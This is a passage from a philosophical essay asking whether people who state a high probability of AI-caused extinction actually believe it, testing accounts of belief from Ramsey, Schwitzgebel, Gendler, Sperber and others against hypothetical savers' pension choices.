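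Suppose also that none of them is lazy, confused about the arithmetic or worried about what the neighbours think. Whether Tom and Ruth believe the probability they state then depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Belief as readiness to act

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed that the strength of a belief is, roughly, the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. He found no feeling in himself that grew stronger when he believed something more firmly. He thought that people judging how strongly they believe something are often judging what they would do in an imagined situation. Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* adds that such judgements can be wrong. Studies of bystanders suggest, for example, that few people step in to stop a violent crime in public, though people like to think they would. Ruth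 could therefore state her credence honestly and still be mistaken about it.

Ramsey's example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right, and sees someone across the fields who would know. Let *q* be the traveller's credence that the road is right, *w* the cost of taking the wrong one, and *c* the cost of walking over to ask. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*) × *w* > *c*.

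The two sides are equal at the longest detour the traveller would make, so *q* = 1 − *c*/*w*. If the wrong road would waste 50 minutes and the traveller would spend at most 10 minutes on asking, the traveller's credence is 80%.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets for the same purpose. On his account, someone equally willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow has a credence of 30% in rain. As Rowbottom notes, this ties belief to a narrow range of behaviour, while Ramsey held that "all our lives we are in a sense betting", so almost any action could count as a bet.

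On both versions, if γ is 1 for all three savers, Maya's credence in extinction is 50%, Tom's is about 10%, and Ruth's is zero, whatever probabilities they state.

### One choice, many beliefs

The test requires knowing what people want, and their choices do not show this separately from what they believe. The same detour can imply different credences, depending on how bad the wrong road would be. If taking it is as bad as losing 50 minutes, a traveller who would spend up to 10 minutes on asking has a credence of 80%. If the traveller is in no hurry and the wrong road is only as bad as losing 20 minutes, the implied credence is 50%. If the traveller is on the way to a wedding and the wrong road is as bad as losing 200 minutes, it is 95%.

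Ramsey knew about this problem and tried to solve it by looking at more choices. He started with an event that a person does not care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads. If they don't mind whether heads or tails wins them the better of two prizes, their credence in heads must be one half. Coin tosses can then be used to measure how much they value different outcomes. A person who is indifferent between $40 for certain and a toss for $100 or nothing values $40 halfway between nothing and $100. Once these values are known, the person's bets on other events reveal their credences.

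De Finetti's definition of credence in terms of bets works for rain because a prize is worth about the same in wet weather as in dry. It fails for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the prize, so taken literally it would give everyone a credence of zero in extinction.

Offers that pay out only if people survive avoid that absurdity, but they reveal only the chance of survival multiplied by the value of money to survivors. Someone who was certain of survival but expected an extra dollar to matter half as much by then would also save $33, and no one could distinguish that person from Maya by making more such offers.

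### A believer who wants nothing

Eriksson and Hájek (2007), in *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, object more fundamentally to defining credences as patterns of preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He does not doubt that the mountain he is looking at is there, but no bet attracts or repels him because he has nothing to gain or lose. The definition implies that he has no credences, which seems wrong. They also argue that even a full record of someone's preferences fits more than one set of credences, unless we assume that the person chooses by maximising expected utility.

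A defender of Ramsey can reply that the monk would act on his beliefs if he came to want something, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. This is a fair answer, but a monk who began to want things might also change his beliefs, and his behaviour would then reveal only the new ones. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that credence is a basic concept, which we understand through its links with evidence, chance and choice but cannot define by any one of them.

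Ruth has ordinary desires, but she may lack the particular one her critics assume. If she has no use for another $17 this year, saving it isn't evidence that she doubts her stated probability of 50%.

### In-between belief

The philosopher Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, thinks it is a mistake to insist on a yes or no answer to whether such people believe what they profess. He starts from Gilbert Ryle's description of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. This person says so, but also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other people. Someone who does only some of this neither quite has the belief nor quite lacks it. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Kaipeng, a convinced Stoic who can defend the claim that death is not bad, yet trembles on the battlefield and takes care to stay alive. Schwitzgebel compares such people to his computer,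 which is stable except after a print job, and which he thinks is better described by saying when it crashes than by calling it stable or unstable.

On this account, Tom and Ruth are both between belief and disbelief, with Ruth nearer to disbelief. She would defend the 50% in an argument and write it on a confidential form, but she would not base her plans on it. Schwitzgebel also thinks a single number often describes such a person poorly, because people can resemble a believer in some respects but not in others.

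He allows for excuses. A skater who keeps quiet because he would enjoy seeing the others fall in still believes the ice is thin. But excuses must have a limit, or we could credit anybody with any belief by explaining away whatever they did. Ruth might reasonably say she keeps her pension for the tax relief. If she then needs a different excuse for her mortgage, another for her bucket list and another for giving no money to prevention, the excuses become harder to accept than the idea that she does not fully believe her number.

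Borgoni, in *Dissonance and Irrationality* (2014), objects that the in-between account misses the conflict inside such people, and argues that in the relevant cases they hold two contradictory beliefs. This describes someone who feels torn better than the in-between account does. Schwitzgebel, responding to an earlier version of the idea, argues that saying someone believes both a thing and its opposite only causes confusion until we specify in what respects they believe each, and that once we have done so, the claim of two beliefs adds nothing. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, accepts that in-between cases exist but argues that they are also possible if a belief is a representation stored in the mind. If so, cases like Tom's don't settle what a belief is.

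Rowbottom suggests that a person's credence may change with the situation. He discusses Antonio, who feels sure of God's existence at the birth of a child but finds the idea foolish when church gossips have invaded his house. Ruth's credence may likewise be 50% at her desk, with the arguments in front of her, and 2% at the bank. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves no answer to what a person believes while mowing the lawn. Rowbottom replies that credences need not shift all the time, only when something triggers a change, and that when they vary with mood, we usually report the value we hold when calm. His view could be tested, since it implies that Ruth would choose a lower pension contribution straight after an hour of reading about AI than on an ordinary morning.

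### Alief

In 2007 a glass walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. A reporter saw one visitor clutch the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other. She must have believed that the walkway would hold, or she would not have stepped onto it. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, says that such a visitor also has an "alief", an automatic bundle of images, feelings and impulses whose content is something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" Gendler once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home, and then searched her bag for the wallet to put the money in, even as she was talking about not having it.

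Ruth's case would be the reverse of the walkway. She would believe she is in danger, but a quiet street and a full fridge would set off an alief of safety. This could explain why she sleeps well, but not her savings, because people do not usually fill in a pension form by reflex. Gendler says that in her cases people's bets, inferences and overall behaviour follow the belief. By that standard, Ruth's savings suggest that she doesn't believe in a 50% risk, and Tom's small cut suggests that he believes in a smaller one.

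Critics doubt that aliefs are needed. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Glüer and Wikforss argue that if an alief explains what people do on purpose, it is hard to tell from an irrational belief, and if it is very different from a belief, the behavior it explains no longer looks like something done on purpose. A defender can accept the second point and keep aliefs to explain trembling, clutching and rummaging in bags, but aliefs then have little to do with whether people save.

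Schwitzgebel also doubts that the mind divides so neatly. Habits do respond to evidence, while considered opinions about politics often don't. When he starts parking in a new place, for example, he soon gets into the habit of turning the other way as he leaves the office.

### Beliefs kept in quotation marks

The anthropologist Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, divides beliefs by how the mind stores them. The mind treats an intuitive belief as a plain fact and uses it freely in reasoning and action, as a mouse does when it notices a cat approaching. A reflective belief is held inside another belief that supports it, such as "it is a scientific fact that..." or "a person I trust says that..." People will sincerely assert and defend a reflective belief, but they may not use it as a premise for anything else.

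The psychologist Hugo Mercier applies the distinction to "Pizzagate", a false story that a Washington pizzeria was holding captives. The Conversation's *Conspiracy theories are dangerous even if they don't affect behaviour* recounts that Edgar Maddison Welch drove there with assault weapons to free them. Another person who endorsed the story left the restaurant a bad review. Unlike Welch, the reviewer apparently did not treat the story as a fact about a real building.

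On this view, Ruth really holds the belief, but in the form "the best arguments I know imply a 50% risk". She can repeat it for years without it changing how she imagines 2050.

One objection to Sperber is that people often act on what others tell them. A traveller who hears from a railway employee that the last train to Oxford leaves at 11:45 goes to the station in time to catch it. Sperber accepts that the traveller may store the departure time as a fact rather than as a quotation. He denies that this always happens, because people only half understand some of what they accept, such as the doctrine that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. If people used such a statement freely as a premise, they could contradict themselves without noticing, so it is safer to keep it as a quotation. People may well do the same with "a 50% chance that superintelligence kills everyone", since few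 have a firm grasp of what superintelligence would be.

Camping's followers are harder for this theory to explain. They got their date second-hand, from a preacher's calculations, and acted on it anyway, so how people acquire a belief does not determine whether they act on it. Sperber can say that the followers had come to treat the prophecy as plain fact, but unless he can say when this happens, he has described the difference between Maya and Ruth without explaining it.

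### Beliefs that mark membership

In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, the philosopher Van Leeuwen (2014) argues that people take a different attitude to many religious doctrines from the one they take to ordinary facts. Factual beliefs, such as that there are almonds in the cupboard, guide people in every setting and tend to disappear when evidence goes against them, while what he calls "religious credence" does neither. (The term does not mean a degree of belief.) He cites research on the Vezo of Madagascar, who treat their ancestors as present and powerful when building tombs or interpreting dreams, but describe death as total annihilation in other contexts. He also cites a study of people leaving cults, in which a conflict of values, such as the guru behaving immorally, set off the last stage of doubt in 71% of cases.

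In a later book Van Leeuwen argues that such attitudes help to hold groups together. A claim that everyone must accept on the evidence can't distinguish members from outsiders. If Ruth works among people who all say 50%, she might hold this kind of attitude toward the number. She would then state it at conferences but not use it when making financial decisions.

Reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schwitzgebel suggests a simpler explanation. One of Van Leeuwen's examples is a churchgoer who blamed a demon for an electric shock from a coffeemaker but also repaired the machine. Schwitzgebel thinks a person could do both while having an ordinary belief in the demon at about 75% confidence, because uncertain people make backup plans. This objection is even stronger for Ruth, who never claimed more than 50%. Still, the two explanations predict different behavior. Someone with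 an ordinary 50% belief should hedge as much at a conference as at the bank, while someone whose belief serves as a badge should sound certain at the conference and act unconcerned at the bank.

In his review, Schwitzgebel also asks why people feel they have to reconcile the two attitudes if they are different. Nobody is embarrassed to imagine a dragon while believing there are none, but many religious people who hear that the Earth is billions of years old either reject the science or reinterpret the scripture. Bloom's professor avoided the question about his pension, perhaps because he too felt a contradiction, or perhaps only because he disliked being caught out in public. The philosopher Levy also rejects the distinction, arguing that religious and factual beliefs both shift with how intuitive they seem at the time. Van Leeuwen defends the distinction in his reply, *Two Paradigms for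 Religious Representation*.

Camping's followers held a religious doctrine in a way that Van Leeuwen would have to classify as factual belief. The subject of a belief therefore doesn't show which attitude someone takes to it, and comparing worry about AI to a religion doesn't establish whether the worriers believe what they say.

Yudkowsky described a related state in his 2007 essay *Belief in Belief*, which borrows Carl Sagan's story of a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When a visitor offers to look, the man says the dragon is invisible. He also says that it makes no sound and that flour thrown into the air would pass through it. Yudkowsky points out that the man knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so some part of his mind expects an empty garage. He may instead believe that it is good to believe in the dragon. Ruth might similarly think that a responsible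 person in her field ought to put the risk at 50%.

Ready excuses are only weak evidence of disbelief, though, because someone who sincerely puts the risk at 50% can also know in advance why they would turn down a bet on extinction. Ruth's expectations for the next two years are better evidence. If she expects the same unremarkable events as a colleague who puts the risk at 1%, and cannot explain why the danger would produce no visible signs, her stated probability resembles the claim about the dragon in that it does not affect what she expects to see.

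### Taking survival for granted

People sometimes plan on an assumption that they would not bet on. Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), describes someone with a limited budget who is deciding how much of a house to build. Since running out of money halfway would be a disaster, they take it for granted that the cost will be at the top of the estimated range. If offered a prize for predicting the true cost, they would name a lower figure. Bratman calls this accepting something in a context, rather than believing it. L. Jonathan Cohen makes a similar distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, belief is a disposition to feel that something is true, which people can't choose to have. Acceptance is a policy of using it as a premise. A lawyer can accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial without feeling that it is true.

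This is the most charitable account of Ruth. She believes the risk is 50%, but assumes she will survive when she plans her pension because she will need one only if she does. Tom does the same in most, but not all, of his plans.

Anyone could defend any stated probability in this way. A man could say that the world will almost certainly end on Friday, make plans for the weekend, and explain that he had merely accepted survival for planning purposes. Bratman would answer that acceptance needs a practical reason and applies only in the context that supplies it, while the belief guides everything else. So Ruth needs a reason to assume survival. At a 50% risk she has quite a good one, since switching from saving $50 to saving $33 would be worth only as much to her as a 6% rise in spending. At a 90% risk, switching to the best plan would be worth as much as a 47% rise, so she would lose much more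 by assuming survival. Her 50% estimate should also affect what she does where the assumption does not apply, such as how she votes or what advice she gives a friend.

The accounts agree about Maya, as long as she is not saving less because she expects to be rich. They disagree most about Ruth:

| Account | Maya saves $33 | Tom saves $47 | Ruth saves $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness to act (if γ is 1) | credence of 50% | credence of about 10% | credence of zero |
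| In-between belief | believes it | in between | in between, nearer to disbelief |
| Alief | believes it | believes in a smaller risk; an alief may explain his calm | probably doesn't believe it |
| Reflective belief | treats it as a plain fact | uses it in a few plans | holds it, but only in quotation marks |
| Religious credence | factual belief | weak factual belief, or a mixture | a badge, if she voices it only in some settings |
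| Belief in belief | believes it | expects some of what it implies | thinks she ought to believe it, if she expects nothing unusual |
| Acceptance | believes it and plans on it | believes it, but assumes survival in most plans | believes it, but assumes survival in all her plans |

Some of this disagreement is about how to use the word "belief". Schwitzgebel says he is recommending a way of talking, and his later essay *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* defends a demanding use of the word partly because it makes people examine how they live. But the accounts also lead to different predictions about what Ruth would do in a new setting, and we can't tell from her savings alone which is right.

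### The number as a report on the evidence

Listeners may not need to know whether Ruth believes her number. A doctor who smokes can tell a patient accurately how much smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, because the figure comes from studies of other people. Keynes wrote in 1921, in a passage that Rowbottom quotes, that "No proposition is in itself either probable or improbable". He thought a probability always relates a claim to some body of evidence. On this view, "50%" can describe how strongly the arguments and data support a claim, and it can be correct even if the person who says it lives as though the risk were zero.

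Such a report is useful only when the speaker would have given a different number if the evidence had been different. Ruth fails this condition if she repeats what her colleagues say, or if she settled on 50% years ago and nothing has changed it since. A listener can ask her what would lower it to 10% and whether any recent event has changed it. The listener can also check her record on forecasts that have already come due, though success in predicting next year's AI models is limited evidence of skill in predicting extinction.

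The doctor's smoking is easy to discount because people find it hard to stop. Some speakers are more like an engineer who certifies a bridge and then drives ten miles out of her way to avoid crossing it. She may know something that is not in her report. Ruth could be in the same position if she thinks the arguments she has read support 50% but doubts them for reasons she has never put into words. An experienced mathematician can distrust a neat proof before finding the mistake in it, and that distrust is evidence against the proof. It would therefore help to ask Ruth for two numbers, as Hinton gave when he separated his own view from the one he reached after listening to others. If she says that the arguments point to 50% but that she would put the risk at 5%, a listener should find out why the numbers differ before using either.
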